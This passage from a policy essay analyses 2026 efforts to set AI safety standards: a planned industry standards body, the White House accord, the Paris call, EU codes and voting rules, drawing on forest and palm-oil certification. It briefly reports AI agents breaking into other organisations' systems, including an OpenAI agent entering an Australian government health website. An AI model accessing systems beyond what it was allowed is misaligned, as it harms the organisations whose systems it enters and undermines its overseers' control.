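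The working group had not decided whether the body should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, already does some testing, but some members of the group doubted that it had the resources to test increasingly complex models.

The people reportedly under consideration come from both American parties. For the senior posts they include:

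- Sriram Krishnan, a former adviser on AI policy to President Trump
- Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden
- Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state
- David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and investor

The candidates for scientific adviser were Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The whole list came from unnamed sources, who said the group had not yet approached everyone on it. If the list is accurate, the companies want people whom outsiders would trust. Christiano would bring rare expertise, but he would also be advising on standards for OpenAI while owing duties to its foundation.

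There is no reliable account of the funding. FINRA depends mainly on its members' fees, and a body modeled on it presumably would too. It would then face the pressure to please paying companies that van der Ven described in sustainability standards. A fee-funded body with three large members could lose much of its income if one left.

Meta and many developers of open models (those whose weights anyone can download) were not expected to be part of the first round of assessments. They could come under the standards later if their models reached a threshold that the body would set. Being left out spares these developers the cost of the tests for now, but others will probably have written the tests by the time the standards cover them. Some people in the industry worried that the standards would become a barrier to entry.

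As of early December 2026, the three companies do not appear to have launched the body. OpenAI's September statement confirmed little beyond the talks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, were still calling for standards in the first days of December. The body's name, timetable, candidates and first members remain unconfirmed.

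### The coalitions of 2026

Leading AI companies publicly asked for common rules in 2026. In July, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body backed by the American government. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the industry should slow down. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) lists Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk among those who supported him. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called on the American government to set formal standards and create a regulator.

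The three companies had begun talks before Amodei's essay, according to unnamed sources in The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed industry-wide coordination and argued that each company should answer for the safety of its own products. According to 李's summary, an earlier plan for a regulator run jointly by government and industry failed because Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed it. In Stan's account, a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration. Both accounts may be true, since officials could have been listening to the two men, but both rely on unnamed sources. The White House then reportedly told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government would do more.

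This division differs from the usual one between industry and its critics, and either beliefs or interests could explain it. Amodei and Hassabis may think the danger is grave, but their companies would also gain if slower or poorer rivals had to pass the same tests. Any slowdown would hurt Nvidia, which sells chips to nearly everyone. Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer whose chief executive called the planned body a cartel, also has a clear interest in the matter.

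Strictly speaking, a cartel is an agreement among competitors to restrict competition. A shared test for dangerous capabilities need not restrict competition, but an agreement to develop models more slowly would come much closer to doing so. Cohere has signed other voluntary texts, including the White House commitments in 2023 and a declaration in Paris in November 2026, so it seems to object less to common rules than to rules written by three larger rivals.

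Civil society groups were also divided. Four signed the Paris declaration, including LawZero, the safety organisation of Yoshua Bengio, who had helped chair the drafting of the EU code. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak to be effective. LawZero and CeSIA both work on the dangers of advanced AI, so they probably disagreed about tactics, much as groups disagree about whether to stay in a drafting group or leave it.

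The organisers of the Pro-Human AI Declaration, another 2026 text, dealt with the problem differently, by leaving industry out. That protected the wording from companies' requests, but no company had promised anything, so the declaration can work only by persuading legislators, customers or the public. A closed process run by critics of the industry avoids one kind of self-interest, but then companies can reasonably complain of exclusion.

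### The White House accord and the Paris call

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. On 9 November, French president Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting of about 50 participants, many on video, that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

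| | White House accord | Paris call |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia; Sakana AI on some lists |
| Governments | United States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway; later also Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
| Civil society | None | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri |
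| Main criteria | Monitoring of dangerous capabilities; controls against unintended hacking; an internal team; a board committee | A common framework for evaluation; disclosure of known risks; means of shutting models down; sharing of information on incidents |
| Outside checks | An auditor or evaluator for each company | Independent evaluators, "where appropriate"; oversight by national authorities |
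| Sanctions | None | None |
| Deadlines | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None |

Anthropic and OpenAI were the only companies to sign both the Paris call and the Washington text. Google, which wants a common standards body, did not sign in Paris, and Microsoft did not sign in Washington. Meta refused the EU code and did not sign the Paris call, but it signed the American texts of 2023 and 2026.

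That may be partly because the accord opens by declaring that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is very close to the argument Zuckerberg had been making against a common body. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which reproduces much of the text, quotes Zuckerberg calling the accord a significant step forward. Companies that wanted common standards got a weaker sentence, which says the signatories will meet to establish standards and best practices.

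Under the accord, outside auditors assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", but the company decides what its controls are intended to do. An auditor could therefore find that a lenient control works perfectly. Safety researchers sought something different in the EU code: tests of whether a model is dangerous. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the text provides for no common auditor and no single method of testing, so two companies could pass very different audits.

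On 3 December the administration and the companies agreed on deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then. The auditors may therefore start work a month before they have minimum standards to check against. The deadlines improve on the 2023 commitments, which had no means of monitoring, because outsiders can ask in January whether a company has an auditor. A company without one faces no penalty, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as nonbinding.

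The Paris call is more ambitious about common methods. In the Government of the Netherlands' version, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), signatories promise a shared framework for evaluating the most capable models and publication of non-sensitive findings in a standard format. The commitment to outside evaluation is much weaker, because developers will support it only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that now allows no outside testing could claim that this is its existing practice.

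The signatories also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. This clause requires nothing in a country whose authorities have done neither. Stanciuc notes that the text contains no shared limits on risk.

The promise to have a way to shut models down has fewer conditions, and it covers training and internal use. It applies only to operations within the developer's control, which excludes copies of an open model that other people run. Another passage mentions the removal of a model's safeguards after release, but also the benefits of open models for research. The signatories included Hugging Face, Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, which all publish or host open models. Their presence may explain the wording, but outsiders cannot check this without drafts or comments.

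Neither text lets an outsider stop a release, as both the Advocacy Coalition Framework and the business-power explanation would predict.

Both texts also concentrate on cyber attacks, weapons and models that act outside human control. Neither names discrimination or privacy among the risks, although rights groups fought hard over both in the EU code. No rights group, consumer organisation or trade union signed the Paris call at its launch, and three of its four civil society signatories specialise in AI safety. The 2023 commitments covered bias, privacy and the protection of children even though companies and officials also settled those among themselves, so closed drafting alone cannot explain the omission. The political agenda had changed by 2026, after AI agents broke into other organisations' systems.

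Small differences between the published versions of the Paris call suggest how little outsiders can see of its drafting. The French text, in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists transparency, incident reporting, risk management "and verification" as urgent, as does the Dutch text. The Canadian version, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), lacks "verification". Somebody may have wanted the word added or removed, or a clerk may have posted an old file. In an open process, a published draft with an explanation might have shown the reason.

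The absences matter at least as much as the wording. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris talks, but neither the United States nor China signed. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* lists no official representative of the European Union among the participants, although the EU has the most detailed AI law of any of the parties. Google, Meta and xAI are also missing, so several of the largest developers have made no commitment under the call.

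### Speed, expertise and candour

The accord appeared 17 days after Amodei's essay, whereas the EU code took ten months and a European standard takes years. Because AI models change every few months, an early text can be more useful than a better one that arrives late. However, the 17 days understate how long the accord will take, because its minimum standards are due four months after signing. The 2023 commitments also came quickly, but more than a year later most signatories had published nothing on how they protected their model weights.

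The argument from expertise is stronger. The people who know most about the newest models work for the companies that build them, and some of what they know is about models nobody else has seen. Closed drafting can also include people from outside the companies, as the reported interest in Barnes suggests. But outsiders who join at the companies' invitation depend on them for access, unlike delegates from national standards bodies.

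A company might also be franker in private. It could tell two rivals and an official how somebody nearly stole its model weights, but it would be unlikely to put that in a public comment. The record since 2023 only modestly supports this idea. All 16 signatories belonged to a forum for sharing information, but Wang and colleagues could credit only seven with belonging to one that actually shared information about risks. Others may have shared such information without saying so publicly.

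### Self-interest, exclusion and delay

The companies have an obvious self-interest, since they write the standards by which others will judge them. They also have good reasons to want effective standards, because an accident at one company would damage the rest. The resulting text will most likely be strict about what all the drafters already do and lenient where strict rules would burden them most. The accord's audit of each company's own controls fits that description, though it may equally reflect the administration's dislike of regulation.

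A code can also disadvantage rivals who had no part in drafting it. Suppose the Standards Authority required every developer to be able to withdraw a model after release. A company that sells access through its own servers could comply by switching the servers off, but a developer of open models could never comply, however safe its model was. The drafters might have a sound safety reason for the rule and also profit from it. Open-model developers can make their case only if they can join the drafting or comment on the draft.

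Critics also fear that legislators will delay regulation because voluntary codes exist. The 2023 commitments were meant to last until regulation replaced them, and more than three years later Congress was still considering bills. If the White House did tell the companies to agree among themselves before the government would act, any company that dislikes regulation has a reason to prolong the talks.

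Other events in late 2026 count against the idea that voluntary texts prevent legislation. Hashim and colleagues describe three American bills, all under consideration within about two months of the accord, that would let the government block dangerous models. On 10 November, the day after the Paris call, Australia announced that it would legislate mandatory protections, including independent evaluation and significant penalties. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) connects the announcement with a review, released the same day, of how an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government health website. In the framework's terms, the breach was a shock from inside the subsystem, and it seems to have mattered more than any declaration. But none of these proposals was law by early December, and most measures in the strongest American bill would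 take effect only after 18 months.

New voluntary texts continue to appear. On 4 December King Charles III presented the Dumfries House Principles, which executives of several large AI companies helped to launch. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that the principles are not meant to shape regulation. With so many texts available, a company can sign the ones that suit it and still appear committed to safety.

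A code written without open drafting may have its largest effect on later law. The accord's signatories acknowledge that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Two of the three American bills would rely on independent organisations to verify models, and the Standards Authority is supposed to accredit auditors. If Congress passed such a bill and the regulator adopted the industry's list of auditors and tests, three companies would have written part of the law's detail. Experts on European standards committees also do this, but their drafts go through a public enquiry and a vote by national delegations.

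## Drafting rules that change the balance between strong and weak groups

Most proposals for helping weaker groups change the procedure through rules on who pays for attendance, how votes count, what participants can see and who leads the drafting. Some of these rules are already in use, but there is little evidence on whether they affect the final text.

### Paying people to take part

Galvagna's interviewees named time as the main barrier to joining a standards committee. Paid participation addresses this directly, with a public body or the standards body paying a charity for its delegate's hours and travel. At the earlier estimate of €28,000 a year for a busy delegate, fifteen civil society delegates would cost €420,000 a year, less than a third of what the EU gives ANEC, the consumer organisation, for its work on all standards.

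Groups that receive EU grants do take part in drafting. ANEC, one of them, has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups. Nobody appears to have compared what similar committees produce with and without such funding, so the funding's effect on the text is unknown.

Funding also leaves some obstacles in place. A grant that covers only train fares, for example, will not help a charity that needs an engineer to read the draft. In *Multi-stakeholder Initiatives on Sustainability*, De Bakker, Rasche and Ponte (2019) reviewed 293 articles on schemes that companies and civil society run together. Many of these schemes had rules meant to give each group an equal part, but the research showed that the rules seldom achieved this in practice. Language barriers and a lack of expertise kept people out, as did a lack of money.

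### Voting in chambers

A committee can also change how it counts votes. Suppose it has 100 members, of whom 60 come from industry, 25 from universities and 15 from civil society. Under a simple majority rule, any 51 votes pass a proposal. Under chamber voting, each of the three groups votes separately and a proposal needs a majority in all three. The table assumes that everyone votes and that a tie fails.

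| | Simple majority | Three chambers that must all agree |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed to pass | Any 51 | 31 industry, 13 academic and 8 civil society |
| Votes needed to block | Any 50 | 30 industry, or 13 academic, or 8 civil society |
| Industry in favour, everyone else against | Passes, 60 to 40 | Fails |
| Industry against, everyone else in favour | Fails, 40 to 60 | Fails |
| Everyone else in favour, joined by 11 industry members | Passes, 51 to 49 | Fails in the industry chamber |
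| All in favour except 8 civil society members | Passes, 92 to 8 | Fails in the civil society chamber |

Voting by chamber lets weak groups block proposals but not pass them on their own. It can also make a strict criterion harder to adopt. If industry is divided over outside testing before release, academics and civil society need 11 industry votes under a simple majority rule but 31 under chamber voting.

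The first draft therefore matters more under chamber voting. If it requires outside testing and industry proposes to let companies test their own models, the change passes under simple majority but fails under chamber voting. If the first draft omits outside testing, industry can stop anyone from adding it under either rule. Industry, like the other two chambers, can also threaten to reject the whole text in the final vote.

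Requiring all three chambers to agree can cause deadlock. Suppose each chamber has an 80 per cent chance of supporting any given proposal, independently of the others. All three would agree about 51 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), so roughly five out of ten proposals would pass. Under simple majority, industry voting as a bloc would decide the outcome alone, and about eight would pass. Real chambers would bargain and probably pass more than five. But when they fail to agree, the existing situation continues, which suits a company that faces no testing requirement.

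The best-known real case is the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), which has certified forests since the 1990s. Its members belong to an environmental, social or economic chamber, and each chamber has a third of the voting weight at the general assembly, regardless of its size. Within each chamber, the weight is split equally between members from the global North and members from the global South. A motion also appears to need a majority in every chamber, which would give each chamber a veto as well as equal weight.

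If the groups had equal weight but no veto, each civil society vote in the committee of 100 would count for as much as four industry votes, and the 40 academics and civil society members could together outvote the 60 members from industry. Companies would then have good reason to leave, as the conventional farm groups left the Leonardo Academy's committee after losing narrow votes.

The FSC has run a global standard with chambers for decades, but its record does not establish whether chambers made the standard stricter, because nobody can observe the same standard under another voting rule. Companies could also use other schemes. According to research that de Bakker and colleagues review, industry set up rival forest schemes that copied many of the FSC's features and carefully left out those that industry disliked.

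Standards bodies that work by consensus could adopt a similar rule. Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, point out that if civil society makes up 15 per cent of the participants and most of that group objects, a committee can still declare consensus after a genuine attempt to resolve the objections. They suggest requiring consensus within each group as a design option for AI standards, but report no trial of it. The nearest precedent they discuss is ICANN, which manages internet names and organises its policymaking bodies by type of participant. People still complain that the companies that sell domain names have too much influence there.

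Chambers also give members a reason to misrepresent whom they work for. In the example, eight votes are enough to control the civil society chamber, and a company could fund small organisations to supply them. Someone would also have to decide which chamber a consultant with undisclosed clients belongs in, and JTC 21 has such consultants among its members. A committee therefore can't run chambers fairly unless it knows who pays its members.

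### Lists of participants and answers to comments

Publishing a list of participants takes almost no effort, and it lets campaigners count who is taking part and small groups find allies. The European Writers' Council had to copy names from a screen to find its allies. Van der Ven recommends that standard setters disclose who comments on drafts and which group each person represents. He found that a scheme's founding organisations sent a disproportionate share of the comments, even when civil society was among the founders.

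Beyond disclosure, he proposes that ISEAL, the umbrella body for sustainability standards, start requiring its members to balance participation between groups. He also suggests open discussions about a standard's goals for people who lack the background to mark up a technical document. These proposals are sensible responses to his findings, but his data come from schemes without such rules and so cannot show whether the rules would work.

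A duty to answer comments would make drafters explain why they rejected a request. The best evidence, from American agencies, is discouraging. Love found that these agencies often cited comments without changing the binding text. A reply still has some value to a group that loses, because the group learns which argument failed and can respond in the next round. Standards committees already settle comments one by one, but in documents that outsiders cannot see.

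Answering submissions is manageable for a code that receives a few hundred. At an assumed 20 minutes each, the 354 submissions on the first draft of the EU code would have taken 118 hours to answer, or about nine hours for each of the thirteen chairs. The true figure would be higher, because one submission can contain dozens of requests.

### What changed in the second EU code

The Commission had a chance to change its procedure when it organised another code under the AI Act, the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content (the marking code). Companies that provide generative AI can sign the first part, which covers marks that let software recognise AI-made text, sound and images. Organisations that use generative AI can sign the second part, which covers labels that tell people about deepfakes. Six independent experts led the drafting, which began in November 2025, and the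 code appeared on 10 June 2026.

| | EU code | Marking code |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the drafters | Separate workshops for providers; one late workshop for civil society | Providers and civil society at the same workshops in November 2025 |
| Disclosure | No list for a participant who asked; minutes of provider workshops reportedly not shared | List of participants and minutes of those workshops published |
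| Time to comment on the first draft | Two weeks | More than five weeks, over Christmas |
| Drafts before the final version | Three | Two |
| Answers to comments | Boxes in the second draft explained some changes | Open questions guided comments; no promise of individual replies |

The clearest improvement for weaker groups was in access. The European Commission's *First working groups convened to advance Code of Practice* (2025) lists providers, makers of detection tools, industry associations, civil society and researchers at the same sessions, and provides the minutes for download. According to the Commission, all participants and observers could attend the plenary sessions, working groups and technical workshops. A charity could hear what providers told the chairs there and reply to it. Private meetings could still have taken place, and the published minutes would not show them.

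The rules on comments changed less. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2025) wrote in the introduction to *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that they had tried to include many of the points raised and to balance conflicting views, but they did not undertake to answer each point. An open consultation had come first, but only participants and observers could comment on the drafts. The chairs planned no further draft after comments on the second closed on 30 March, so participants had no published text to react to in the last months, as with the EU code.

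The published participation figures need careful reading. Bontcheva and colleagues counted 187 written submissions to the public consultation and "hundreds of participants" in the process. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* refers to "over 187 participants", which looks like the number of submissions relabelled as participants.

About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026. This number is weak evidence about the new procedure, because organisations that only use generative AI could sign this code but not the earlier one.

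It is also unclear whether the better access made the text stricter. The first draft asked providers to combine several kinds of mark, including digitally signed information in the file and an imperceptible watermark, because no single technique met all the Act's requirements. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025), in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, report that the code does not prescribe a single technique for the same reason, and that providers will test robustness with their own methods until common benchmarks exist.

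The missing threshold suits providers, but it also has a technical cause. In a small test by Nemecek and colleagues, detectors recognised nine of ten watermarked text and audio samples, but only one of twenty after ordinary edits such as paraphrasing or a change of speed. They still recognised 19 of 20 edited image and video samples. Fairer meetings could not have produced a threshold, because nobody had yet agreed how to measure it. A researcher could now use the minutes and participant list to trace who asked for what in November 2025, which was not possible for the provider workshops on the EU code.

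### Who should lead the drafting

Karen Yeung, a law professor at Birmingham, and Patricia Shaw, a consultant, would take some standards away from the standards bodies altogether. Their report, which the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* summarises, proposes two tracks:

- Track 1 keeps the present system for standards that mainly make products work together or set minimum levels of health and safety.
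- Track 2 is for products that affect many groups in many settings, where those groups' interests conflict directly with the provider's or the need to protect them is politically disputed. The Commission would preside over the drafting and issue the result as common specifications.

Yeung and Shaw put the AI Act's standards on Track 2 because they concern rights such as privacy and non-discrimination. When it became clear that JTC 21 would miss its August 2025 deadline, Yeung and Shaw urged the Commission to issue specifications in place of the standards, which the Act already allows.

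The proposal is untested, and Yeung and Shaw call for further work on one of its hardest parts, the criteria for assigning a standard to a track. A standard on human oversight of medical AI concerns both patient safety and patients' rights, so companies would argue for Track 1 and rights groups for Track 2 before drafting began. Putting a public authority in charge also doesn't guarantee equal access, since providers still got their own workshops under the EU code. The marking code suggests that the authority's procedures matter at least as much as whether it is in charge.

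Mueller and Yoo reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that private standards from open bodies are imperfect but the best option available, and that critics should compare them with regulation as it works in practice. Well-resourced companies also dominate comments to regulators and lobby legislatures, so moving a decision to government does not remove their advantage. Companies understand the technology better than officials do, and their interests often conflict with one another. Private bodies can also revise a text faster and apply it across borders.

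Their historical evidence comes mostly from technologies that have to work with each other. In the 1980s, many governments backed a carefully planned set of internet standards called OSI. It lost to simpler protocols that engineers had tested in working networks before approving them. The web's developers later left one standards body for a new one because they found the first too slow.

These examples fit Track 1, which Yeung and Shaw would leave to private bodies anyway. A company gains from adopting the same network protocol as everyone else, but Mueller and Yoo concede that it may gain nothing, at least in the short term, from adopting a standard against discrimination.

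Mueller and Yoo offer three reasons why companies would still adopt such standards: fear of regulation, existing laws on discrimination and negligence, and public anger at any company that chose a weak standard over a more legitimate one. Fear of regulation depends on a government that might act. They mention the second Trump administration's hostility to regulatory agencies as a reason to prefer a cheaper system, but that hostility also makes the threat of regulation less believable. The threat is stronger in the EU because the duties are already law. As for public anger, a weak text on facial recognition still appeared after privacy groups left the American talks.

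Both sides want open meetings and a stronger voice for groups outside industry. They disagree about who should settle questions of value, such as how much discrimination is tolerable. JTC 21's own experts told Galvagna that lawmakers should decide how much risk to people's rights is acceptable, which supports Yeung and Shaw on this point.

### How a stricter rival changed the palm oil standard

There is better evidence for Mueller and Yoo's view that competition between standards can improve them. In *Ratcheting up Private Standards by Exploiting Coopetition*, Jespersen, Grabs and Gallemore (2024) studied how members of the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO), most of them companies that grow, trade or use palm oil, came to vote overwhelmingly for zero-deforestation criteria in November 2018. They reconstructed the process from more than 160 interviews, minutes, members' reports and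 consultation comments.

Nine years earlier, growers had nearly walked out over a plan to cut emissions that would have limited the clearing of forest and peatland. In 2013, the members adopted only soft requirements. By then Greenpeace, a former member, was working mainly from outside. Since 2007 it had campaigned against well-known brands that bought palm oil from cleared land, and many of them responded with their own promises to avoid deforestation.

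The companies then needed a way to tell which land counted as forest. Greenpeace, a non-profit called the Forest Trust and the producer Golden Agri-Resources had begun testing one in 2011. Their High Carbon Stock Approach relied heavily on satellite data and left less to an auditor's judgement than the RSPO's method did. In 2014 a few RSPO companies and campaign groups founded the Palm Oil Innovation Group, which built a stricter standard around this approach, partly to push the RSPO to improve.

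The rival gave reformers leverage because it reduced the value of the RSPO's certificate. Some refineries would no longer take certified growers' oil. The RSPO tried to compete by adding an optional stricter tier, but the tier's definition of forest was weaker than the rival's and only six growers were ever certified under it. When the RSPO consulted on its main standard in 2017, respondents asked for the rival's method by name in 54 per cent of the comments on deforestation. Two of these comments came from coalitions of dozens of retail and restaurant companies. Investors managing almost $7 trillion also supported the change, and several people who worked in both organisations kept them talking. RSPO members could adopt a finished method instead of negotiating one clause by clause, although they agreed to exempt countries with more than 80 per cent forest cover.

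The leading companies might have left for the rival. Nestlé showed this risk in 2018, when the RSPO suspended it for not filing an annual report and Nestlé replied that its approach was fundamentally different from the RSPO's. Several zoos, which belong to the RSPO as environmental members, removed Nestlé's products from their shops, and the company was back in the RSPO in little more than two weeks.

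The case seems to contradict van der Ven's finding that requests to weaken a standard succeed most often. Jespersen and colleagues note that a standard with competitors can lose members if its rules are strict. But here powerful buyers wanted stricter rules, so keeping those buyers meant strengthening the text.

The study covers a single case, which the researchers explained after the fact. An RSPO-supported project paid part of their salaries and travel, although they state that the RSPO's staff had no role in the analysis. The study also explains why a rule was adopted, not whether it saved any forest. Earlier research found that RSPO certification had negligible or modest effects on forest loss. Rivalry also does not always raise standards. Most of the work on competing standards that de Bakker and colleagues reviewed treats the competition as a problem, because it can start a race to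 the bottom.

Jespersen and colleagues identify three conditions that helped: outsiders could trace fires and cleared land to particular companies, some campaign groups cooperated with industry while others attacked it, and companies gained more from the industry's shared reputation than from acting alone.

The first condition is harder to meet in AI because the evidence of what a model did is often in its developer's logs, whereas satellites can photograph a plantation. The second condition largely holds, since some safety and rights groups work with AI companies while others campaign against them. Whether the third holds is uncertain. An accident at one developer could damage the others, which gives them a common interest, but Meta argues that each company should answer for its own products.

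Reformers would also need a finished test and customers who insist on it. Even if safety groups and two developers published a detailed procedure for outsiders to test models before release, banks, hospitals and governments would still have to refuse models that had not passed. In the palm oil industry, a small number of traders handle most of the world's supply, so pressure on them reached thousands of suppliers. AI, by contrast, has many customers and few leading developers, and a hospital that insisted on the test might have to accept a less capable model. Government procurement is probably the closest equivalent to a large palm oil trader, because one purchasing rule can cover many contracts.

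The palm oil campaign also took more than a decade and two reviews of the standard. A rival test for AI would probably come too late for a code drafted in ten months, but it could influence the reviews that the AI Office must hold at least every two years.
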